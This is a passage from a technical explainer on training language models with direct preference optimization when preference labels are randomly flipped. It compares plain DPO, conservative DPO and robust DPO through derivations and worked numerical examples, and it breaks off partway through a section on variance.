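# Provably robust preference optimization when preference labels are flipped at random

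## Preference labels, direct preference optimization and the random-flip model

Preference optimization methods train a language model on comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the chosen ones. Any large set of these preference labels contains some that are reversed, because an annotator clicked the wrong button, misread the question or lost concentration. Robust preference optimization aims to learn from data with such errors what could have been learned from correct data. A method is provably robust when a theorem limits how much the errors can harm the trained model, under stated assumptions about how they arise.

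The simplest assumption is that label errors occur at random, at the same rate across all labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) used this assumption in *Provably Robust DPO* to prove what they describe as the first guarantees for a practical preference optimization algorithm. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used training method whose loss function is based on a model of how people choose.

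### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, two responses and a label. The label marks one response as preferred (the "winner"), usually written y_w, and the other is written y_l. The label doesn't show how much better the winner is, so inferring strength of preference from many labels requires an assumption about how that strength affects which response is chosen.

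The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is, and response A beats response B with probability

p = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any real number into a probability. Equal rewards give p = 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 5 gives 0.993. Read backwards, the reward difference is the log-odds of winning, ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no choice probability, so comparisons can pin down rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

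Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted neural networks to human comparisons in this way. Their contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and a separate policy then learned to collect the fitted reward. Work on language models kept the recipe and added a brake. The policy π, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses, should maximize

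E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π produces. The second term penalizes π for differing from the reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model before preference training. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) under π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, a policy can move to responses on which nobody has checked the learned reward, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

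This objective has an exact solution, π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), in which Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) runs over every possible response, which makes the formula hard to use directly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is the margin,

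z = β { log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] },

where θ stands for the weights under training. The trained policy thus doubles as a reward model, and σ(z) is the probability it implicitly gives to the label. The DPO loss is −log σ(z), averaged over the dataset. No separate reward model is necessary, and no reinforcement learning.

At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref, so z = 0 and every pair has loss ln 2, about 0.69. A pair with z = 2.2 has loss 0.11, and one with z = −2.2 has loss 2.3. Each training step raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, in proportion to σ(−z). This weight is about 0.1 when the policy agrees with the label (z = 2.2) and about 0.9 when it disagrees (z = −2.2), so labels that contradict the policy have the largest effect on the update, whether or not they are correct.

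Suppose that annotators compare the same A and B many times and prefer A a share p of the time. Let z be the margin of A over B, so that a label for B has margin −z. The average loss is −p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z). Its derivative, σ(z) − p, is zero at z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the reward difference. With enough clean labels and a flexible enough policy, DPO therefore learns the true margin.

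The margin includes the factor β, so when β is small, a small margin can mean a large change in the policy. If response A beats response B in 90% of comparisons, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by 9 when β = 1 and by 9^10, about 3.5 billion, when β = 0.1.

### The random-flip model

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan add one step to this account. After the annotator has formed a preference, chance reverses the label with probability ε, the flip rate, where ε is below one half. The learner sees only the outcome. A can end up as the recorded winner in two ways: the annotator chose A and no flip occurred, or the annotator chose B and a flip did. The noisy win probability is therefore

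p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

An equivalent form is p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). Flips shrink every preference toward ½ by the same factor, so p̃ always lies between ε and 1 − ε. When ε < ½, the response more likely to be preferred remains so after flipping. At ε = ½ the factor is zero and the labels carry no information about preferences. A flip rate of ε with one set of rewards produces the same data as a flip rate of 1 − ε with all those rewards negated. Labels alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so the model assumes ε < ½, meaning that most labels are not flipped.

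The idea is older than DPO. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random. Half of these random answers agree with the real preference, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%, and the formula gives p̃ = 0.05 + 0.9p. They made this assumption because raters have a constant probability of error, however large the difference in reward. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of error shrinks towards zero as the difference grows, and at a reward difference of 10 the worse option wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons. With a 5% flip rate, it wins at least once in 20, however bad it is.

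"Random flips" bundles together four premises, and each does a different job.

- Independence: a flip in one label makes a flip in another neither more nor less likely. This is what lets errors average out as the dataset grows. An annotator who reads the scale backwards for a whole afternoon produces a block of reversals, and a few such blocks can push one dataset's share of wrong labels far from ε.
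- One rate for all pairs: the same ε applies to an easy arithmetic question and to two long essays. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, keep the two stages, first a choice and then a flip, but call a rate that ignores the content ungrounded and let ε vary from pair to pair.
- Symmetry: a choice of A turns into a label for B as often as the reverse. If the two rates differ, the order can break. Suppose A wins 60% of the time, 30% of choices of A flip to B and only 10% of choices of B flip to A. Then p̃ = 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46, and the weaker response leads. Showing the responses in random order evens out slips that favour one side of the screen. It does nothing about slips that favour the longer answer.
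- A known rate: undoing the shrinkage requires the value of ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their theory that the learner knows it, and tune it by cross-validation in practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* gives no source for its 10%, as *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out; the later paper fits the corresponding constant to data.

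Beneath all four lies the Bradley-Terry model itself, which has to describe the choices before any flip occurs.

### Why disagreement is not a flip rate

The model has two sources of randomness, the annotator's choice and the flipping of the recorded label. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B 70% of the time and today picks B. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will pick B 30% of the time, so her choice is not an error, and a label that records it correctly is clean. A flip occurs when, for example, she picks A but the dataset records B. Two annotators with her preferences, choosing independently, disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) even if the flip rate is zero.

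Simulations of human feedback in reinforcement learning have separated random choice from accidental label flips. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses an artificial teacher that first draws a Bradley-Terry choice and then reverses it with probability ε to imitate a slip. One of its test teachers makes Bradley-Terry choices without slips. Another always prefers the behaviour with the higher reward but slips 10% of the time. The slipping teacher mislabels 10% of the time on every pair, however close the rewards, while the Bradley-Terry teacher's error rate falls as the reward difference grows. The learning algorithms tested often did poorly with either teacher. The two sources of error can also combine. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulated users with flip rates between 0 and 20% on top of random choices, and their total error rates, measured against the true reward, were mostly between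 15% and 40%.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the gains from preference training grow with the number of comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human annotator and scored 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 300,000 pairs. In the noiseless version of the dataset, the response with the higher score always wins, while in the noisy version each label is a Bradley-Terry draw from the same two scores. The two versions differ on 33.6% of the labels, even though the procedure has no step that flips labels.

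Solving the flip formula for the clean probability gives p = (p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With that 33.6% as ε, a pair that A wins 90% of the time would have a clean win probability of (0.9 − 0.336)/0.328, or 1.72, which is impossible. For pairs with weaker preferences, the formula would give possible probabilities but badly exaggerate the preferences.

Whether randomness in choices counts as noise depends on the purpose of training. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines flipped data and Bradley-Terry-sampled data separately, then treats both as noise. It measures success by how often the learned margin has the right sign, and both kinds of randomness reduce that to a similar degree. Under an extra condition, its bound for flips also applies to sampled choices with small adjustments. But if training is also meant to learn the size of the margin,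 the sampled choices are useful, because the occasional choice of the weaker response is the only evidence in the labels of how close the two responses are. If the better response won every comparison, p would be 1, the log-odds would be infinite and the DPO loss would keep falling as z grew without limit. A method that removed these occasional choices along with the flips would lose the information needed to estimate the size of the margin under the Bradley-Terry model.

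Papers on robust DPO sometimes conflate incorrect preference labels with ambiguous pairs. Chowdhury and colleagues, for example, describe noisy pairs as "incorrect and ambiguous", but their flip model covers only the incorrect ones. An ambiguous pair has p near one half and needs no correction.

Human annotators also disagree because they want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two public datasets and found that annotators diverged over the better response in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. They trace over 75% of these disagreements to factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts, and conclude that most reflect individual taste and not annotator error. The exact share is uncertain, because the researchers judged the causes themselves from a sample of pairs and agreed with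 each other only moderately. The overall finding is consistent with the distinction in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) between disagreement from slips and unclear instructions, which careful work can remove, and disagreement that comes from people's beliefs and experience. Pooling people with different tastes may make the Bradley-Terry model fit poorly, because a single reward function need not fit the mixture, but it does not reverse anybody's label. The rate at which annotators disagree with each other or with a reward model is therefore not an estimate of ε.

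### A worked example

The calculations from here on use one pair of responses, A and B. A beats B with probability p = 0.9, so the true margin is ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, about 2.20. With a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the noisy win probability is p̃ = 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. The expected counts in 1,000 comparisons are as follows:

| | Label says A | Label says B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator chose A | 720 | 180 | 900 |
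| Annotator chose B | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The learner sees only the bottom row. Of the 260 labels for B, 180 are flips and 80 are genuine choices, but the learner cannot tell from a single label which kind it is. Someone who knows that ε is 0.2 can still use the totals to compute (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, and then the margin of ln 9, without finding out which labels were wrong.

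## What plain and conservative DPO learn from flipped labels

### The limit of uncorrected DPO

Plain DPO applies its usual loss to the flipped labels, in which A wins a share p̃ of the comparisons instead of p. The average loss is therefore lowest at the noisy log-odds, z = ln(p̃/(1 − p̃)), also written logit(p̃). For the pair in the worked example, this is ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05, less than half the true margin of 2.20. Collecting more labels does not correct the error, because they only bring the estimate closer to 1.05.

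The effect on the policy is larger than these margins suggest. With β = 0.1, the clean optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by about 3.5 billion, but the optimum on flipped labels multiplies them by about 35,000.

Since flips leave the likelier winner ahead, a free margin for each pair keeps the right sign, and stronger preferences still get larger margins. But the loss of strength is uneven. With ε = 0.2, plain DPO learns the following:

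| Clean win probability p | True margin | Noisy win probability p̃ | Learned margin | Share of the true margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.794 | 1.35 | 29% |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.7994 | 1.38 | 20% |

For close pairs, the learned share of the true margin approaches 1 − 2ε, here 60%. For near-certain pairs, the learned margin stays below ln((1 − ε)/ε), here ln 4 = 1.39, because p̃ cannot exceed 1 − ε. A response that loses 99.9% of clean comparisons therefore gets nearly the same learned reward as one that loses 99%, although their true rewards differ by 2.3. Dividing all learned margins by 0.6 would restore the close pairs but raise the last row only to 2.3, a third of its true value.

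### When pairs share parameters

A language model uses the same weights to produce the margins for all pairs, so what it learns from one comparison carries over to others. Uneven shrinkage of the margins can then reverse the order of two responses, even if every pair's label is equally likely to be flipped.

Suppose that a response's reward is the sum of 4.60 for being correct, 1.39 for being concise and 1.39 for being polite, and that the two responses in each training pair differ in only one trait. Without flips, the correct response would win 99% of its comparisons, and the concise or polite response 80%. With a flip rate of ε = 0.2, plain DPO learns a value of 1.35 for correctness and 0.75 for each of the other traits. It still ranks every training pair correctly, but it can make mistakes when traits conflict. For example, a correct but long-winded and rude response has a true margin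 of 1.82 over a wrong but concise and polite one, and would win 86% of clean comparisons. The learned margin is 1.35 − 1.51 = −0.16, so plain DPO prefers the wrong response. If the training data also contained such mixed pairs, no set of trait values would match all the noisy win probabilities, and the fit would be a compromise that depends on how often each kind of pair occurs.

In one special case, DPO trained on flipped labels still orders the responses correctly in every pair. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) studies margins of the form z = θ · φ, where φ is a vector of features of the pair and θ the parameters. The direction of θ determines which response is ahead in each pair, and its length scales the margins. Suppose that flips are independent of the features and that the features are distributed alike in all directions, as uncorrelated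 Gaussian features with equal variances are. The θ that minimizes the average DPO loss is then a positive multiple of the true one. This follows from symmetry, because the chance of a label depends on φ only through its component along the true θ, so any pair that pulls the fit to one side of that direction has an equally likely mirror image that pulls it to the other. The flips only shorten θ, which has the same effect on the policy as training on clean labels with a larger β.

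The simulations by Luo and colleagues fit this account. Under random flips, plain DPO and rDPO, which uses an unbiased loss, had the same average error in the angle of θ, 0.383. The relative error, which also includes error in the length of θ, was 0.632 for DPO and 0.406 for rDPO. Training on the correct labels gave an angle error of 0.150, so flips make the direction less precise in a finite sample, and removing the bias did not recover that precision.

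The symmetry argument concerns the average loss over unlimited data. Luo and colleagues expect it to carry over to finite samples in their setting but do not prove it. The argument also requires symmetric features, which there is no particular reason to expect in real preference data. In the example with three traits, the training pairs lie only along three axes, which is far from symmetric.

### Two derivations of conservative DPO

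Preference datasets rarely hold many labels for the same pair. For a pair with a single label and a free margin z, plain DPO has no finite optimum, because its gradient weight σ(−z) is positive for every finite z. A flexible enough policy, trained for long enough, drives the margin towards infinity in favour of the recorded winner, even if the label was flipped.

Eric Mitchell, a co-author of the DPO paper, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) as a remedy in a 2023 technical note on noisy preferences. It applies label smoothing, a technique from classification. A classifier normally trains against a target that gives the recorded class probability 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing mixes this target with a uniform distribution over all K classes, which has weight r, so the recorded class gets 1 − r + r/K and each other class gets r/K. The technique first improved the Inception image classifier,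 and *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that it also brings a network's confidence closer to its accuracy.

A preference label has two classes. Smoothing at rate r = 2ε leaves weight 1 − ε on the recorded winner and puts ε on the other response, and the DPO loss becomes

L_cDPO(z) = −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z).

Chowdhury and colleagues reach the same formula from the flip model. If the policy gives the recorded winner a clean win probability of σ(z), then the probability of seeing this label after flips is (1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z). Maximum likelihood would minimize the negative logarithm of that sum. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a weighted average is at least the weighted average of the logarithms, so

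−log[(1 − ε)σ(z) + εσ(−z)] ≤ −(1 − ε) log σ(z) − ε log σ(−z).

The right-hand side is the cDPO loss, which is therefore an upper bound on the exact noisy loss. Minimizing the exact noisy loss directly is a separate method, the likelihood correction.

The gap between the bound and the exact loss depends on the margin z. At z = 0 both equal 0.69. With ε = 0.2, the exact loss is 0.30 and the bound 0.54 at z = 2.2, and they are 0.23 and 1.01 at z = 5. As z grows further, the exact loss levels off at 0.22, since a fifth of the labels should contradict even a very confident policy, while the bound keeps rising by about 0.2 per unit of margin. Minimizing the bound instead of the exact loss therefore favours margins close to zero.

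### The gradient and the finite optimum

The gradient weight of cDPO is (1 − ε)σ(−z) − εσ(z), which simplifies to σ(−z) − ε, the DPO weight less a constant. At ε = 0.2, a label that contradicts the policy at z = −2.2 has weight 0.7 instead of 0.9, and a label at z = 0 has weight 0.3 instead of 0.5. The weight reaches zero when σ(−z) = ε, that is at

z = ln((1 − ε)/ε),

which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2 and 2.20 for ε = 0.1. Beyond this point the weight is negative, and the update lowers the recorded winner relative to the other response. A pair with one label thus has a finite optimum, and further training cannot push its margin away without limit.

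That optimum is the same for correct and flipped labels. If a flip made B the recorded winner, cDPO settles at a margin of 1.39 for B. With β = 0.1, this still multiplies the policy's odds in favour of the wrong response by 4^10, about a million. The constant also doesn't single out suspicious labels. Under plain DPO, a label at z = −2.2 has 1.8 times the weight of one at z = 0. Under cDPO it has 2.3 times the weight, so labels that contradict the policy gain relative influence.

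Some ways of softening a label avoid these negative weights. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes label relaxation, which replaces the smoothed target with a set of acceptable predictions. For two classes, any prediction that gives the response labeled worse a probability of at most α has zero loss. The gradient is therefore zero once the margin reaches ln((1 − α)/α), whereas cDPO shrinks large margins.

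The title of Mitchell's note also mentions identity preference optimization (IPO), another variant with a finite optimum. In the form that Chowdhury and colleagues give, IPO replaces the logistic loss with the squared loss (z − ½)², so a single label pulls the margin to ½ whatever the flip rate. If A wins a share p̃ of many comparisons, the average loss is smallest at z = p̃ − ½. Flips multiply this optimal margin by 1 − 2ε for every pair, which reduces it from 0.40 to 0.24 in the worked example. IPO avoids the uneven shrinkage of the log-odds because it does not estimate log-odds.

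### A second flip

With many labels for the same pair, the bias of cDPO comes into view. A label for A contributes weight 1 − ε to A, and a label for B contributes ε. The average target for A is therefore

(1 − ε)p̃ + ε(1 − p̃) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p̃.

This is the flip formula again, applied to a probability that flips have already shrunk. Substituting p̃ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p gives

p + 2ε(1 − ε)(1 − 2p).

In the worked example, conservative DPO's target is 0.9 − 0.32 × 0.8 = 0.644, which gives a margin of ln(0.644/0.356) = 0.59. Plain DPO doesn't correct for flipped labels, yet its margin of 1.05 is closer to the true margin of 2.20.

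cDPO's label smoothing acts like a second, independent flip of each label. Two flips cancel when both occur, so the combined flip probability is 2ε(1 − ε). On labels with 20% flips, cDPO with the correct ε therefore has the same limit as plain DPO on labels with 32% flips. The distance of the win probability from one half is multiplied by (1 − 2ε)², here 0.36, and no learned margin can exceed 0.75. At a flip rate of 40% the factor is 0.04, and a pair with a true margin of 2.20 has a learned margin of 0.06.

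In the worked example, cDPO counts each label as correct with weight 0.8. This is accurate on average, since 800 of the 1,000 labels match the annotator's choice, but 720 of the 740 labels for A are correct (97%) and only 80 of the 260 labels for B are (31%). Counting 97% of the labels for A and 69% of the labels for B as choices of A would recover the 900 true choices of A. cDPO instead counts 0.8 × 740 + 0.2 × 260 = 644. The smoothing weight would be the right probability for every label only if A and B were equally good, in which case the pair would contain no preference to learn.

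Choosing a smaller ε in the cDPO loss reduces the damage, but with unlimited labels, no positive ε brings the learned margin closer to the true one than plain DPO (ε = 0) does. Chowdhury and colleagues call cDPO biased for the related reason that its loss, averaged over flips, differs from the DPO loss on clean labels. In the language-model experiments of Luo and colleagues, cDPO with the true flip rate did worse than plain DPO.

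Earlier work on classification found the same identity. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, observed that smoothing is equivalent to injecting symmetric noise into the labels, so it seems to amplify the problem it is meant to relieve. For preference data, Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, derived the corresponding limit when no labels are flipped. Smoothing with parameter α moves the learned probability from p to p + α − 2pα, exactly as a flip rate of α would.

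### When shrinkage helps

These limits apply to unlimited data. With few labels, an estimate that is too cautious on average can be closer to the truth than one that varies more. Huang and colleagues analysed this as a trade-off between bias and variance in the gradient. A single unsmoothed label gives a gradient that is right on average but varies widely, because the target is either 0 or 1. Smoothing at α = ½ removes the variance but also removes all the information in the label. For a pair whose labels favour A with probability q, the expected squared error of the gradient is smallest at α = 2q(1 − q), which is 0.18 at q = 0.9 and 0.5 at q = 0.5.

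In the worked example, cDPO's advantage disappears at about three labels. Suppose we use the average target over n labels to estimate p = 0.9. Under plain DPO this average is the share of labels for A, and under cDPO with ε = 0.2 it is 0.2 plus 0.6 times that share. With one label, the expected squared error is 0.22 for plain DPO and 0.13 for cDPO. With three labels, both errors are about 0.09. With four, plain DPO has the lower error, 0.074 against 0.083, and it stays lower as labels accumulate because variance falls and bias does not.

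It is hard to say where a language model falls on this scale. Each pair may have only one label, but similar pairs affect the same weights, so the effective number of labels behind a margin depends on the size of the dataset and how much the model generalizes. Huang and colleagues tested smoothing in logistic regressions with little data relative to the number of features, such as 50 observations of 20 features. Setting α to the smaller of q and 1 − q gave a lower average test loss than no smoothing. But this experiment used the true probabilities to choose α for each observation, whereas a constant ε cannot vary between pairs. Their method for DPO estimates α during training from how often the labels contradict predictions made with a given confidence. Even in the limit, this method shrinks probabilities toward 0.5, so a pair with p = 0.9 ends at 0.82.

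Chowdhury and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues used the same smoothed loss in 2024 to train reward models, which did better than unsmoothed ones when preferences were noisy. In classification, *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* (2023) notes that smoothing is competitive with loss-correction methods under label noise. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) cites Lukasik and colleagues' explanation that smoothing helps by partly correcting labels and keeping the network's weights small. *An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derives an optimal smoothing level for generalization and supports it with experiments on noisy labels.

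These results transfer to DPO only in part. A classifier usually only has to rank the right class first, and for that a target of 0.644 is as good as 0.9. DPO also depends on the size of the margin, which sets the policy's odds and which smoothing compresses. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* observed a similar problem in distillation, where a small network learns from the outputs of a larger one. Larger networks trained with smoothing were worse teachers because their logits, the scores from which a network computes its probabilities, had lost information. Unlike the effect of an ordinary regularizer, the compression persists with more data, because smoothing amounts to a different loss function, as *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification* argues for logistic regression.

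Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, worked out when smoothing stops being useful. Suppose that a classifier trained on clean labels would do best on test data with a smoothing rate of r*, where r* = 0 means no smoothing. If the labels have symmetric flips at rate ε, the rate that recovers this same classifier is

r = (r* − 2ε)/(1 − 2ε).

Flipping labels already smooths the loss somewhat. If r* is 0.4 and ε is 0.1, the best smoothing rate falls to 0.25. At ε = 0.2 it is zero, so the plain loss on flipped labels needs no more smoothing. At higher flip rates the formula gives a negative rate. Similarly, on small benchmark datasets with artificial flips, Wei and colleagues found that smoothing was better at low noise and that negative rates became more competitive as noise grew.

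If clean data need no smoothing, r* is zero and every positive flip rate requires a negative r. For ε = 0.2, r is −0.67, which puts weight 1.33 on the recorded winner and −0.33 on the other response. These are the weights of the unbiased loss in rDPO, which subtracts a fraction of the loss for the opposite label, whereas cDPO adds a fraction of it.

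## The unbiased loss and the likelihood correction

### Two equations for the corrected loss

Let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the DPO loss. When the annotator chose A, the clean loss is ℓ(z), where z is the margin of A over B. In a share ε of such cases the recorded label favours B, and plain DPO computes ℓ(−z) instead. An unbiased loss L allows for this error in advance. Its value depends on the recorded label, but its average over the flip equals the clean loss. The annotator may have chosen either response, so L has to satisfy two equations:

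(1 − ε)L(z) + εL(−z) = ℓ(z)

εL(z) + (1 − ε)L(−z) = ℓ(−z).

The first covers a choice of A and the second a choice of B. Multiplying the first by 1 − ε and the second by ε, then subtracting, removes L(−z). The factor left on L(z) is (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so

L_rDPO(z) = [(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

This is the loss of robust DPO (rDPO). It uses the method of unbiased estimators, which Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues developed for binary classification in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). Nagarajan Natarajan also co-wrote the rDPO paper.

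The 2013 version allows each class its own flip rate, so it can also correct for flips that are more common in one direction. In the earlier example, where 30% of choices of A and 10% of choices of B flip, a label for A gets the loss [0.9ℓ(z) − 0.3ℓ(−z)]/0.6, and a label for B gets [0.7ℓ(−z) − 0.1ℓ(z)]/0.6. Since A has 46% of the labels, the average weight on ℓ(z) is 0.46 × 1.5 − 0.54 × 0.167 = 0.6, the clean win probability. Using this version on preference data requires a rule that separates the two classes, such as longer and shorter responses, and a known flip rate for each.

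Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended the method to any number of classes. They put the flip probabilities in a matrix and multiply the vector of losses, one for each possible label, by the inverse of that matrix. They call this backward correction because the inverse reverses one step of the noise process.

### The unbiasedness lemma

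Chowdhury and colleagues state the property as a lemma. For every policy and every ε below one half, the average of L_rDPO over the flip, given the clean label, equals the DPO loss on the clean label. If the clean label has margin z, the average is

{(1 − ε)[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)] + ε[(1 − ε)ℓ(−z) − εℓ(z)]} / (1 − 2ε).

The two ℓ(−z) terms cancel. The coefficient of ℓ(z) is [(1 − ε)² − ε²]/(1 − 2ε) = 1, which completes the proof.

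In the worked example, a label counts 4/3 towards its recorded winner and −1/3 towards the other response. The 740 labels for A and 260 labels for B give A a total of 740 × 4/3 − 260 × 1/3 = 900 and B a total of 260 × 4/3 − 740 × 1/3 = 100. These totals match the annotators' true choices, so the average loss is lowest at the true margin of ln 9, about 2.20.

Chowdhury and colleagues also derive the loss by choosing scores for A and B whose log-odds equal the clean log-odds z. The score for A is σ(z)^(1−ε)/σ(−z)^ε, and the score for B is the same expression with z replaced by −z. The negative logarithm of the score, divided by 1 − 2ε, is the rDPO loss. The uncorrected probabilities σ(z) and σ(−z) also have log-odds z, so the lemma, rather than the matching of log-odds, distinguishes rDPO from plain DPO.

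The lemma holds for a policy chosen before the labels are flipped. But training selects the policy with the lowest loss on one set of flips, so that policy's measured loss tends to be lower than its clean loss. The difference becomes small when there is enough data relative to the number of parameters.

### The loss as a function of the margin

Because σ(−z) = e^(−z)σ(z), the loss for the opposite label is ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z. Substituting this into the rDPO loss gives

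L_rDPO(z) = −log σ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

The same substitution turns the cDPO loss into −log σ(z) + εz. Both methods add a term linear in z to the DPO loss, but with opposite signs. At ε = 0.2, cDPO adds z/5, which penalizes large margins, and rDPO subtracts z/3, which rewards them.

The gradient weight of rDPO is σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε), the DPO weight plus a constant. The constant is 0.33 at ε = 0.2, 2 at ε = 0.4 and 4.5 at ε = 0.45. It strengthens the update from every label, including the flipped ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO moves faster than DPO in the wrong direction on a flipped label, and point out that correct labels outnumber flipped ones. The exact balance follows from the formula. For a clean label with margin z, the average weight in the direction of that label is

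(1 − ε)[σ(−z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)] − ε[σ(z) + ε/(1 − 2ε)] = σ(−z),

the weight that DPO would have on clean data. Without the constant, the average is σ(−z) − ε.

The constant also makes the weights more equal. Under rDPO with ε = 0.2, a label that contradicts the policy at z = −2.2 has weight 1.23 and a label at z = 0 has weight 0.83. The ratio is 1.5, compared with 1.8 under plain DPO and 2.3 under cDPO. Neither rDPO nor cDPO identifies suspicious labels.

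The rDPO loss differs from the plain DPO loss by a term linear in the margin z, so both have the second derivative σ(z)σ(−z). The rDPO loss is therefore convex in the margin despite its negative term. Natarajan and colleagues proved more generally that the corrected loss stays convex if the original loss is convex and has the same curvature for both labels. The logistic and squared losses meet this condition. The rDPO loss is also convex in the parameters θ of a log-linear policy, because the margins are linear in θ, but it is not convex in the weights of a neural network.

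### A loss without a lower limit

As z grows, −log σ(z) approaches zero while −εz/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling, so the rDPO loss for a pair with a single label has no lower limit and no finite optimum. At ε = 0.2, the loss is 0.69 at z = 0, −0.63 at z = 2.2 and −3.33 at z = 10.

Plain DPO has no finite optimum for such a pair either, but its weight on the pair approaches zero as z grows. At z = 10 the DPO weight is 0.00005 and the rDPO weight is 0.33. If the margin is free to vary and is trained by gradient descent with a constant step size, it grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps under plain DPO, and in proportion to the number of steps under rDPO. If the label was flipped, rDPO moves the policy towards the wrong response at that same steady rate.

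Repeated labels can create a finite optimum. Suppose that A wins an observed share q of the labels for a pair. Setting the derivative of the average rDPO loss to zero gives

σ(z) = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which is the flip formula solved for the clean probability, with the observed share in place of p̃. This equation has a finite solution only if q lies strictly between ε and 1 − ε. When q is greater than 1 − ε, labels for A are more common than any clean win probability could explain, and the average loss falls without limit as z grows.

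Such shares are common when a pair has few labels. In the worked example, A wins each label with probability 0.74, and a finite optimum requires a share between 0.2 and 0.8. The share falls outside this range 63% of the time with five labels, half the time with 10 and about 10% of the time with 100. Avoiding such shares takes far more labels when the preference is strong. With p = 0.99, p̃ is 0.794, so even 1,000 labels give a share of 0.8 or more about a third of the time. With 1,000 clean labels, plain DPO would have no finite optimum only if every label favoured the same response, which happens in about one in 23,000 datasets.

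When pairs share parameters, other pairs can stop the drift. If the policy is log-linear and θ moves ever further in a fixed direction, a label that agrees with the direction eventually lowers the loss by ε/(1 − 2ε) per unit of margin, and a label that contradicts it raises the loss by (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε). A finite optimum therefore exists only if, in every direction, the contradicting labels account for more than a share ε of the total absolute margin. Plain DPO only needs each direction to be contradicted by at least one label. A model with few parameters and many noisy labels will usually satisfy the rDPO condition, because flips and genuine minority choices together contradict any direction often enough. A model large enough to fit every label, flips included, cannot satisfy it.

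A large language model trained with one label per pair thus needs something outside the loss to keep its margins finite, such as bounded parameters, regularization or early stopping. Chowdhury and colleagues assume bounded parameters and bounded network outputs in their theorems. In their experiment on film reviews, they trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs on a set of 10,000, so they used each pair 1.6 times on average and the margins had little chance to grow very large. The coefficient β does not limit the margins, because in the DPO loss it only sets how much the policy must change to produce a given margin.

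Patrini and colleagues note that the corrected loss can be negative and that inverting the flip matrix can cause numerical problems. To fix the second problem, they suggest mixing the flip matrix with the identity matrix, which describes labels without flips. For two responses, this is the same as assuming a smaller flip rate. Halving an assumed rate of 0.4, for example, reduces the constant in the gradient from 2 to 0.33 but leaves part of the bias uncorrected.

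### Variance

Unbiasedness comes at the cost of noisier training. A flip changes the plain DPO loss by |z|, since ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z. It changes the rDPO loss by |z|/(1 − 2ε). Chowdhury and colleagues give the variance for the unnormalized loss, which is (1 − 2ε)L_rDPO, as

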